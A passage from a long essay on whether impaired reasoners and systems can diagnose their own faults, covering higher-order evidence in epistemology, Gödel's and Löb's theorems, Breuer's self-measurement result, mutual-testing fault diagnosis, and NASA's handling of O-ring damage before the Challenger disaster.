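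This answer requires her to give up a belief that her evidence supports. Christensen illustrates the problem in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* with a pilot solving a puzzle for fun. A reliable friend has told her in a note that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola were. She correctly works out that if Karla was born in May, Layla was too. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude that may impair her reasoning. If she now doubts the conclusion but still trusts the note, she breaks the laws of probability, because a conclusion can't be less likely than the premises that guarantee it. Christensen accepts that the requirements of rationality conflict here. He thinks her best option is to doubt the conclusion, even though her beliefs will still be imperfect.

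Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson have defended a different answer, called level-splitting, on which the pilot should stay confident about the fuel but doubt whether that confidence is rational. This has the advantage of using all her evidence, since the readings determine what she thinks about the fuel and the altimeter determines what she thinks about her reasoning. But she ends up thinking, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show it." Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while thinking it irrational.

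Horowitz describes a detective who works through the night and concludes, correctly, that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner then tells him that he usually misreads evidence when he is tired. If the detective stays sure that Lucy is guilty while granting that the evidence probably doesn't show it, he seems plainly irrational. Horowitz also argues that someone who reasons this way could bootstrap, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge, by counting each conclusion as another success.

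Level-splitting also leaves less room for doubt than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* shows that someone who knows she is 99% sure of something can't consistently think there is, say, a 30% chance that she is wrong about it. The pilot is wrong only if she doesn't have enough fuel, and she gives that a 1% chance. She can doubt that she reasoned well, but she can't consistently raise her estimate of the danger to her passengers because of it.

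Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with a pilot who carries on despite a warning that her reasoning may be impaired. In her view, the pilot believes what the evidence supports, but her disposition to ignore such warnings is bad because it will often lead to mistakes. For catching faults, that disposition matters more than one belief that happened to be right.

Titelbaum and Declan Smithies defend a steadfast answer, on which the ideal response is to stay confident about the fuel and dismiss the doubt about what the readings support. Titelbaum assumes that akrasia is always irrational. If the readings support the pilot's conclusion, she should believe it, so she can't also rationally believe that they don't support it. He writes that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Smithies thinks that an ideally rational person always knows what her evidence supports.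 A real pilot can't meet that standard, and he thinks the best she can do is keep her belief while doubting that it is rational.

Critics find the steadfast answer dogmatic. It also doesn't help a pilot whose calculation is wrong, because that pilot would feel just as entitled to dismiss the warning. The asymmetry reply to the dream argument has the same weakness.

Miriam Schoenfield suggests that a plan can be the best to follow without being the best to make. Someone who needs to leave at 10:30 but always runs late may do best to plan to leave at 10. Similarly, the pilot's best plan would be to believe what the readings support, if she could be sure of carrying it out. Because she can't, she may do better to plan to distrust sums she does at high altitude. Horowitz objects that judging plans by their results would also favour a plan to eat a sandwich before reasoning, which hardly seems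 a rule of rational belief. This objection is a problem for a theory of rationality, but the pilot could still follow such advice, for example by putting on an oxygen mask before doing her sums.

### Why suspect reasoning can't clear itself

The pilot might try to dismiss the doubt by arguing that her readings show she has enough fuel, which is what she concluded, so the altitude can't have affected her. She happens to be right, but a pilot who had miscalculated could have made the same argument. Many philosophers who think she should lower her confidence reject this argument using a principle called Independence, which requires a person to judge how reliable a piece of her reasoning was without relying on that reasoning.

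In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen describes Alicia, who works through the birthday puzzle and becomes 99% confident of her answer. She then learns that she has been given a drug that makes people's confident answers to such puzzles wrong 30% of the time, even when they feel clear-headed. Under Independence, she must set her proof aside and treat herself as a measuring device with a known error rate. Confident answers reached on this drug are right about 70% of the time, so she should be about 70% confident. Her reasoning still counts for something, because she would have no reason to favour this answer if she hadn't reached it.

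Someone who learns that her reasoning may be impaired doesn't have to ignore everything about the evidence or how she used it. In one of Christensen's examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. One knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s in them, and he can see three 7s on the bill. This gives him a reason to trust his own answer, though he can't simply assume his sum was right. In another example, a doctor uses one blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. She can still trust the simple reasoning, even though both conclusions came from the same test.

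Under Independence, a person whose judgement is suspected of being impaired can't clear herself by pointing out how sensible her judgements seem to her. But she can cite her past record in similar conditions, or ask someone unaffected to repeat her calculation. Leite's rule for a man who may have miscalculated has the same effect.

Kelly objects that setting aside first-order evidence makes it too easy to be rational. If a pilot who miscalculated lowered her confidence to the same level as one who calculated correctly, her mistake would no longer count against her. Christensen replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the pilot who calculated correctly is still more rational because she got every step right. But if both pilots know the same things about their condition, it is hard to see why one should fly more cautiously than the other.

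### Putting a number on the doubt

Calibrationism is the view that a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable she can expect to be in reaching it. Roger White set out a version in 2009, though Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* lists him among those who argue against lowering confidence in cases like the pilot's.

Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 60% chance that she is hypoxic. Her conclusion is 99% likely to be right if she is not hypoxic and 50% likely if she is. Her confidence should then be (0.4 × 0.99) + (0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.70. The table gives her confidence for other chances of hypoxia.

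| Chance that she is hypoxic | Confidence that she has enough fuel |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% |

A finger clip that measures blood oxygen might lower her estimate of the chance that she is hypoxic from 60% to 5%. She could then be 97% confident in her answer without redoing the sum. Repeating the sum in her head would help much less, because hypoxia could cause an error both times.

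The 50% in the bottom row is for a pilot who had no idea, before she did the sum, whether she had enough fuel. Schoenfield shows that reasoning no better than chance should leave someone as confident as she was before she reasoned. If the pilot had started out 80% sure because she had filled the tank, she should return to 80% on learning that she was definitely hypoxic.

Some faults should lower confidence even further. In an example Christensen gave in 2010, a drug makes 80% of people get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time. Someone who learns he has taken it should think the answer he finds obvious is probably false.

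Sherrilyn Roush's recalibration applies the same idea to ordinary overconfidence. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a witness who saw a murder at close range is confident that the killer is number three in a police line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when the event was stressful. To recalibrate, she corrects her confidence as she would correct the reading of an instrument with a known bias. If witnesses who were 95% sure were right 70% of the time, she should be 70% sure.

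She still has to decide which witnesses to compare herself with. Those who had a long look in good light may be much more accurate than witnesses in general, but she may be too ready to count herself among them.

Other philosophers say a person should match her confidence to what she thinks it is rational to believe, averaging the possibilities if she is unsure. This gives much the same result for the pilot but causes trouble in an example of Williamson's. A woman glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes, but she can't see its position exactly, so she should be most confident in 20 and a little less confident in 19 and 21. If the hand is at 19 or 21, she should be less confident in 20 than she is. She can therefore work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, even though it is exactly right.

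Elga and Christensen conclude that it can be rational to doubt whether one's own belief is rational. Others reply that a rational person can't be unsure what her evidence is. Calibrationists don't need to settle this dispute, because they ask how often a person is right. An outsider can also measure this more easily than how rational she is.

### Objections to calibrationism

Calibrationism can undermine itself. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen imagines a philosopher, Connie, who thinks people should revise their opinions towards those of experts who disagree with them. She has lost confidence in a theory of knowledge because most experts reject it. Then she learns that most experts also reject her principle and think people should make up their own minds. By her own principle, she should come to agree with them, but if she does, it seems she should return to her original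 opinion of the theory. Her principle therefore appears to require her both to lower her confidence in the theory and to raise it again. Any view that takes higher-order evidence seriously faces a similar problem.

Elga's solution is to exempt such principles from doubt. Christensen replies that Connie's principle never requires her to do whatever she currently thinks is rational. It still requires her to doubt the theory, even though she now thinks this doubt irrational. That is a form of akrasia, which Christensen argues is sometimes reasonable. He imagines a student whose teachers have convinced him that beliefs based on past experience are usually true but never rational. The student can sensibly expect his sandwich to nourish him while thinking this expectation irrational, because he doesn't take irrationality as a sign of error. The tired detective can't defend his conclusions this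 way, because tiredness would make them unreliable as well as irrational.

If Christensen is right, the pilot would be wise to doubt her calculation even if a clever passenger persuaded her that calibrationism is false.

A further objection is that the doubt may never stop, because the pilot's 60% estimate also comes from her reasoning. If she discounted her 70% confidence in the same way again, it would fall to 58%, then to 53%, and on towards 50%. But repeating the discount would count the same altimeter reading several times. She needs to discount again only if she has a separate reason to distrust her estimate.

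Lasonen-Aarnio raises a more general version of the problem. If doubt can override any rule of reasoning, it can also override the rule for handling doubt. We then need either an endless series of rules, each handling doubt about the one before, or a rule that no doubt can override. If one rule can have that protection, she asks, why not the rule that the pilot should believe what her readings support? Joshua Schechter suggests that there may be a limit to how much checking we can reasonably expect of people, so that they may stop once they have done what they can. This would let the pilot stop checking and land the plane, though it doesn't identify a rule that is beyond doubt.

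The most practical objection is that an impaired pilot may misjudge the evidence of her impairment. Elga avoids the problem by assuming, in a footnote, that hypoxia doesn't affect the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news that she may be hypoxic. But hypoxia can cause euphoria, and a pilot who feels wonderful may put her chance of being hypoxic at 5% when the evidence supports 60%. She will then be 97% confident when she should be 70%, even though she has followed the rule as well as she can. Calibrationism can still be right about how confident she should be, but the people who most need it may be the worst at applying it. Pilots who rehearse their symptoms on the ground partly avoid the problem, because they don't have to estimate probabilities in the air.

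### Which doubts should count

Elga thinks some disturbing facts about where a belief came from shouldn't weaken it. He imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard, went to Oxford, and now holds a view he would have rejected at Harvard. If Oxford made him accept his teachers' arguments too easily by his own standards, he is like the pilot and should be less confident. But if it gave him different standards of argument, and he applies them perfectly, Elga thinks learning this gives him no special reason for doubt.

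This does not excuse everyone whose standard has shifted. The man who drives home drunk every Friday, for example, presumably accepts that normal driving means driving as he would when sober, so he is misapplying a standard he already holds.

A person also needs to separate doubts like the pilot's from those of a philosophical sceptic. The pilot can't show that she has enough fuel if she sets her sum aside, just as she can't show that the sun will rise tomorrow if she sets aside all reasoning from past experience. Most people would change their minds about the fuel but not about the sun. Christensen and Katia Vavova explain the difference by saying that people should revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, not merely when they lack independent reason to think they are right. The pilot has such a reason because she knows how often people at her altitude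 get their sums wrong, while the sceptic has no similar record to point to.

Schoenfield argues in *Deferring to Doubt* that this distinction can't guide someone who is deciding what to believe. While the pilot is deciding, she either relies on her sum or she doesn't. If she does, she has excellent evidence that she got the answer right despite the altitude, so lowering her confidence seems to ignore that evidence. If she doesn't, she has given up her reason for thinking she has enough fuel, so she will be unsure. Whether she had a good independent reason for the doubt makes no difference in either case. The same is true of someone wondering whether to trust past experience. Schoenfield considers whether a person could deliberate from some neutral position, and replies that any set of commitments either permits the reasoning in question or doesn't.

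She concludes that people can't use reasoning aimed at the truth to decide which doubts to give in to. Giving in simply happens to them. She allows that Christensen and Vavova's distinction may still be correct about what is rational, but it wouldn't help the pilot make up her mind.

When a person's reasoning may be impaired, someone else may be able to decide what she should doubt. Schoenfield imagines an engineer programming a robot to explore Mars. The engineer thinks the robot will do no better than chance at certain calculations when its battery is low, so she programs it to discard those results then. She doesn't program it to discard everything it has stored about Earth, because she has no doubts about that. The robot couldn't justify this pattern of doubts for itself, but the engineer has a good reason for it.

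Schoenfield warns that this won't answer a sceptic, since the engineer also relies on past experience. But an airline can write safety rules without answering sceptics. It can look up the conditions in which pilots have made mistakes, and require anyone flying in those conditions to put on a mask and have someone on the ground check the fuel.

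## Mathematical results on systems that check themselves

An engineer can specify exactly what a robot will do, but a doctor can't do this for a patient. When a system is specified that precisely, mathematicians can sometimes prove what it can and can't establish about itself. The proof shows which assumptions any limits depend on, and it applies only to systems that satisfy them.

### A system that proves its own consistency

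A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a machine to check each step. The system is consistent if its axioms and rules never yield both a statement and its negation. Inconsistency is a serious fault because, under the usual rules of logic, one contradiction implies every statement the system can express, including 0 = 1.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the second shows that no consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, meets this modest requirement, and so do the usual axioms of set theory.

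Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that a claim about proofs became a claim about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has one, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G. In *Gödel's theorems*, Detlefsen (1998) explains that the second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside the system, which proves "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

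An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Among systems that meet the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency, so such a proof shows that the system is inconsistent.

The theorem doesn't apply to some weaker systems. The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency, though they can't prove that any two numbers have a product. Such a proof is still not evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent system would also prove itself consistent.

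A consistent formal system can also prove that it is inconsistent. Suppose a logician adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged system is consistent too. But the enlarged system contains all of Peano arithmetic, so it proves its own inconsistency.

Gödel's theorem limits a system's ability to prove its own consistency, but contradictions can still be found. If a system contains a contradiction, listing its proofs one by one will eventually reveal it. In 1901, Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the axioms of Gottlob Frege's system. However, a search that hasn't yet found a contradiction can't show that the system is consistent.

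The theorem also concerns only what someone can derive within the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians can prove the consistency of many theories by other means, but some of these means are better checks than others. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory includes that arithmetic, so a contradiction in the arithmetic would also be a contradiction in set theory, which would then prove anything. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof that uses a weaker arithmetic together with a principle about infinite orderings that Peano arithmetic can't prove. A contradiction in Peano arithmetic wouldn't automatically spread to these assumptions, so his proof is a more independent check.

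### Löb's theorem and self-trust

A system that can't prove its own consistency might still be able to endorse its proofs one at a time. For a particular statement P, it might prove "if this system proves P, then P is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove this only when it can already prove P. If □P stands for "the system proves P", the theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

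The system can prove this fact about itself, which logicians write as □(□P → P) → □P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the subject to a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Henkin asked about a sentence that amounts to a claim that it is provable, whereas Gödel's sentence amounts to a claim that it is unprovable. Henkin's sentence could apparently be either provable and true or unprovable and false. The system can prove that if the sentence is provable then it is true, because that is what the sentence means, and it follows by Löb's theorem that the system can prove the sentence.

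Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose a system proves "if P is provable, then P", and we add "not P" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original system doesn't prove P. But if the original doesn't prove P, adding "not P" can't create a contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding "not P" creates a contradiction only if the original system already proves P, so the original system must prove P.

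Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how strict the result is. Most mathematicians would readily agree that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But if that conditional statement could be proved within Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic would also prove the conjecture itself. In general, Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves.

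Mathematicians may still have good reasons to trust Peano arithmetic, such as their understanding of what numbers are. Löb's theorem shows only that the system itself can't give them a general guarantee that what it proves is true. The philosophical problem of epistemic circularity is similar, but there the person can usually produce the circular argument, and the dispute is over how well it supports its conclusion. In Löb's case, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it already proves P, which an inconsistent system does for every P.

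Raymond Smullyan applied Löb's theorem in 1986 to idealised reasoners, with belief in place of proof. Such a reasoner believes "if I believed P, then P would be true" only if it also believes P. Smullyan called such reasoners modest. They draw every logical consequence of their beliefs and follow exact rules for forming beliefs about their own beliefs. Ordinary people do neither, so a careful woman can think that she wouldn't believe her front door was locked unless it was, and still have no idea whether it is locked.

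### An apparatus inside the system it measures

Other results concern physical measurement rather than proof. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or randomly.

A machine with one switch and one lamp illustrates the classical case. The lamp is meant to light when the switch is on, but it may fail. The machine has four possible states:

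| Switch | Lamp | Does the lamp show the switch correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| On | Lit | Yes |
| Off | Unlit | Yes |
| On | Unlit | No |
| Off | Lit | No |

The lamp has only two states, so it can't distinguish the machine's four states. A lit lamp is compatible with a machine that is working and with one whose lamp is stuck. An engineer could add a second lamp to show whether the first is right, but the machine would then have eight states and the two lamps only four patterns. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same reason in general terms, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or ways to vary, than the whole that contains it.

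Breuer's result covers present states, which leaves open whether an apparatus could record the state of the whole system a moment earlier. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) examines this possibility in a simplified, deterministic physics. An observer there measures an object with a pointer, and the measurement disturbs the object by an amount that depends on the pointer's momentum, which the observer doesn't know. Measuring that momentum with a second pointer causes a new disturbance, which depends on the second pointer's unknown momentum, and the same problem recurs with each added pointer. To work out the disturbance, the observer would need to know the starting state of some part of the apparatus without having measured it in this way.

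A diagnosis rarely requires telling apart every possible state of a system. A machine with ten parts, each working or broken, has 1,024 possible states, but its owner may only want to know whether anything is broken. One lamp is enough to show that, provided the lamp works. Breuer's theorem guarantees that an apparatus inside the system it measures will miss some differences between the system's states, but it doesn't show whether those differences are harmless or include the fault the owner is worried about.

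Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, object to the step in Breuer's argument that replaces statements about a system with sets of its physical states. Physicists use "measurement" both for an interaction between physical systems and for somebody's experience of seeing a result. Hansen and Wolf doubt that any formal language can capture everything an observer might report about her experience, and without that assumption the formal contradiction doesn't arise. They offer this as a philosophical position, not a proof. The objection matters more for people than for machines, because the lamp's two states can't distinguish the machine's four under any account of experience.

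### Units that test one another

Gödel, Löb and Breuer all found limits, but Preparata, Metze and Chien obtained a more encouraging result in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967). They considered a computer whose units test one another and report a pass or a fail. A sound unit always gives the right verdict, but a faulty one may give either verdict, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. An engineer must work out from the verdicts which units are faulty, knowing only that there are at most t of them.

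Preparata and colleagues proved that the engineer can be sure of succeeding only if there are at least 2t + 1 units and at least t others test each unit. These conditions aren't always sufficient, but Hakimi and Amin's *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) showed that they are when no two units test each other. Researchers still use the model to study networks of processors, as in *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025).

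The smallest case has three units and at most one fault. The units form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C and C tests A.

| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

Each combination of verdicts fits at most one row, so the engineer can always tell which unit is faulty, or that none is. She looks for a pass followed by a fail. Suppose B passes C, and C fails A. If C were faulty, B would have to be faulty too for passing it, which would make two faults. So C is sound and A is faulty. Three fails can occur only if at least two units are faulty.

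The ring is a counterexample to the general argument that a system can't diagnose a fault affecting the processes behind its self-report. One of the three verdicts comes from the faulty unit and may be wrong, but the other two are enough to identify that unit.

Two units that test each other can't always reveal which one is faulty. Suppose A and B each judge the other faulty. Either A is faulty and wrong about B, or B is faulty and wrong about A. Repeating the tests may not help, since the faulty unit may keep giving the same wrong verdict. Some other results would identify the faulty unit. If A judged B sound and B judged A faulty, for example, A would be the faulty one, because a sound A would have detected a fault in B.

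The same difficulty arises in larger systems whenever faulty units could make up half the total. With four units and two faults, each pair might pass its own members and fail the other pair, and the engineer couldn't tell which pair was sound. Each unit also needs at least t testers. With fewer, all its testers might be faulty, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the unit was faulty as well.

*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the faulty units when there are at most t of them. For any two different sets of at most t units that might be the faulty ones, some unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. The condition fails when A and B accuse each other and no other unit tests them, because both testers are suspects. In the ring, C can help decide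 between A and B because it tests A and is sound whichever of the two is faulty.

Engineers need fewer tests if they repair a system in stages. To identify two faulty units among five in a single step, they need ten tests, two of each unit. If the five units test each other in a ring, only five tests are needed. Engineers can't always identify both faulty units from the results, but they can always identify at least one, replace it, and test again.

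### When there are more faults than expected

The engineer can misdiagnose the three-unit ring if two units are faulty. Suppose A and B are faulty and C is sound. A may pass B, and B may fail C, while C correctly fails A. The same verdicts could occur if only C were faulty, so an engineer who assumes at most one fault will replace C, the only sound unit.

Two faults can't produce three passes, however, because a sound unit passes the next unit only if that one is sound too, and so on round the ring. Three passes therefore mean that the units are either all sound or all faulty. If all three are faulty, they may all pass one another, and the engineer will see the same results as if nothing were wrong.

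How much this matters depends on how the faults arise. Suppose each unit independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a faulty unit's verdicts are random, with pass and fail equally likely. After three passes, the chance that all three units are faulty is about 1 in 5,800. Now suppose instead that the only possible fault is a failure of the units' shared power supply, which has a 10% chance of happening and would make every unit faulty and every verdict a pass. After three passes, the chance that all three units are faulty is still 10%.

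The engineer can't use the verdicts to check her assumption about the number of faults. If every unit is faulty, any combination of verdicts is possible, so no combination can rule out that every unit is faulty. She has to base her limit on other evidence, such as records of how often these units have failed and whether they failed together.

### Applying the results to people and institutions

Philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue about whether the mind is a machine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such applications as controversial. One difficulty in applying them to diagnosis is that people can contradict themselves without believing everything. A man may believe that his meeting is on Tuesday and also that it is on the 9th, which is a Wednesday, without concluding that 0 = 1. Consistency is also the wrong thing to check in many cases. For example, a drunk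 driver's beliefs about his fitness to drive may be consistent but false.

An institution more closely resembles a set of units that test one another, since its departments can inspect each other's work. But a competent auditor can miss a fault, whereas a sound unit in the model never does. If A is sound but misses a fault in B, and C correctly passes A, then the verdicts will either be three passes or the combination that indicates C is faulty. A single oversight by a sound department can therefore hide another department's fault or cause a sound department to be blamed for it.

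In another respect, the model's assumptions are more cautious than many institutions need. It allows faulty units to give any verdicts, including those that colluding liars would choose. Anyone who can find the fault under that assumption doesn't have to decide whether a misleading department is dishonest or mistaken. But the model leaves out useful evidence, such as a record showing that a careless department makes predictable kinds of mistakes.

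The reasoning about rival explanations applies more widely than the theorem. Suppose a shop's takings are short every Friday, and the manager and the cashier each blame the other's counting. Further statements from either may not settle the matter, because each is a suspect under one of the two explanations. A camera recording of the cash drawer could settle it if neither of them could have altered the recording.

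## Institutions that investigate themselves

If the shop with the missing takings belongs to a chain, head office will probably want a report, and someone who works for the chain will write it. Institutions report on themselves through staff surveys, which collect what individuals are willing to say; internal audits, which compare records with rules; incident reviews, which reconstruct what went wrong; and official statements, which give the version that the leadership has approved. The people who produce these reports hold posts in the institution and often depend on the same records, budgets and superiors as the people whose work they describe, so a fault in the institution can affect its reports too.

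### Who the observer is

A driver who says he is fit to drive is reporting on his own condition. In a company, the technician who noticed a crack, the manager who heard about it and the board that signed the safety statement may believe different things.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, even if none of them believes it personally. On this account, a board can easily know what the company believes, because the board adopted the belief. But knowing this doesn't help the board diagnose a failure in the company's judgment, just as a drunk driver can accurately report that he believes he is fit to drive without recognizing that he is impaired.

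Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's view can also depend on how it combines its members' judgements. Suppose three members of a safety committee each answer three questions about a rocket's seal.

| Member | Is the seal damaged? | Would a damaged seal endanger the flight? | Does the seal endanger the flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
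| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member is honest and reasons consistently. If the committee votes only on the last question, it will give an all-clear, even though most members think the seal is damaged and most think a damaged seal is dangerous. An investigator who saw only that vote would miss the disagreement behind it.

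### How an institution loses a warning

Warnings can be lost as they move up an organization. If they have to go through four levels of management, and each level passes on four in five, only about 41 in 100 will reach the top. Leaders may also hear about a problem without hearing how serious it is. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this structural secrecy. It can happen without anyone hiding anything, because senior people depend on those below them for both the facts and the judgement of what they mean.

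People may also keep quiet to avoid trouble. The business theorist Chris Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat but also stop them from finding out what caused it. A manager might tell his staff to be frank and also never to bring him surprises. They can't always do both, but everybody acts as if they could. Nobody mentions the contradiction, or that mentioning it is off limits. If a survey then asks staff whether they feel free to raise problems, those who don't may be afraid to admit it and say that they do.

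Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, described something similar at NASA. According to Defense.info's *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (2026), he thought well-meaning people may defend their organisation by treating a threat as trivial, avoiding it, or sending it to studies and meetings until everyone loses sight of the main issue.

In other cases, people receive the warning and discuss it openly, but they judge it by a standard that has shifted, much as someone who sleeps too little for weeks may come to see his tiredness as ordinary. Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster is the best-known study of how this can happen.

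### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift it. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rockets, had known for more than four years that the gas sometimes damaged these rings.

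In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol dealt with O-ring damage in the same way each time. They saw a sign of danger, formally recognised that the risk had grown, investigated, formally accepted the risk, and let the shuttle fly.

| Date of flight | What engineers found | How NASA came to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring that should not have eroded at all | Tests showed that a ring with deeper damage would still seal |
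| 1984 | Erosion appeared on several flights | The damage was within the limit from the tests |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had got past the first ring | The second ring had held, and such cold seemed unlikely to recur |
| April 1985 | In another type of joint, the first ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded the second | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

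After the first case, the standard changed from "no erosion" to "no more erosion than the tests allow". Later damage then seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the problem. Vaughan explains that the warnings were also hard to read at the time. Some flights came back with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The cold launch seemed too unusual to worry about. Eventually damage became so common that engineers thought it showed the joint was behaving as predicted.

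People mostly followed the rules. Before each flight, NASA held a four-level review in which specialists could challenge every assessment of risk. But the reviewers relied on the engineers' own analysis of the rings, so reviewers at each level accepted the conclusion they received from below. Completing the procedure convinced people that they had done everything possible for safety. NASA stopped flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, partly because it had a schedule to keep and needed money from Congress every year.

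The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and according to a Columbia Magazine profile of Vaughan, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade them. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. After years of accepting damaged rings, NASA in effect expected the engineers to prove that the flight was dangerous, when a safety review would normally require proof that it was safe.

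The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he attacked one of the arguments for accepting damage to the rings that sealed the booster joints. After the flight of January 1985, officials noted that gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam should not have cracked at all, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

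He found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, although the engines had not caused the accident. Originally, two sample engines had to run for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest time at which anyone had found a crack. Defenders of the limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without one, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, people argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, which meant that no engine had failed.

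### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman also asked how likely the shuttle was to fail. Working engineers put the chance of losing it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
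| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose estimate was more than 300 times lower than their own. Rocketdyne's engineers were also far more optimistic than the outsider, so the table doesn't show a simple split between sensible engineers and foolish managers.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights were weak evidence about its risk of failure. A run of 24 successes would have been almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, but would still have had a 79% chance if the risk was 1 in 100. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3. The damaged rings and cracked blades were better evidence, as Feynman pointed out, because a vehicle as safe as the managers claimed shouldn't have kept coming close to failure.

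NASA also had a larger record to consult. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The objection seems to confuse how safe a crewed rocket ought to be with how safe it is. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

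Feynman left open whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to themselves or only to other people. They needed better information if they believed their own figure, and a reason to be honest if they didn't. An outsider couldn't tell from the official estimate whether they believed it.

### Columbia and the independent authority

After the Challenger disaster, the presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

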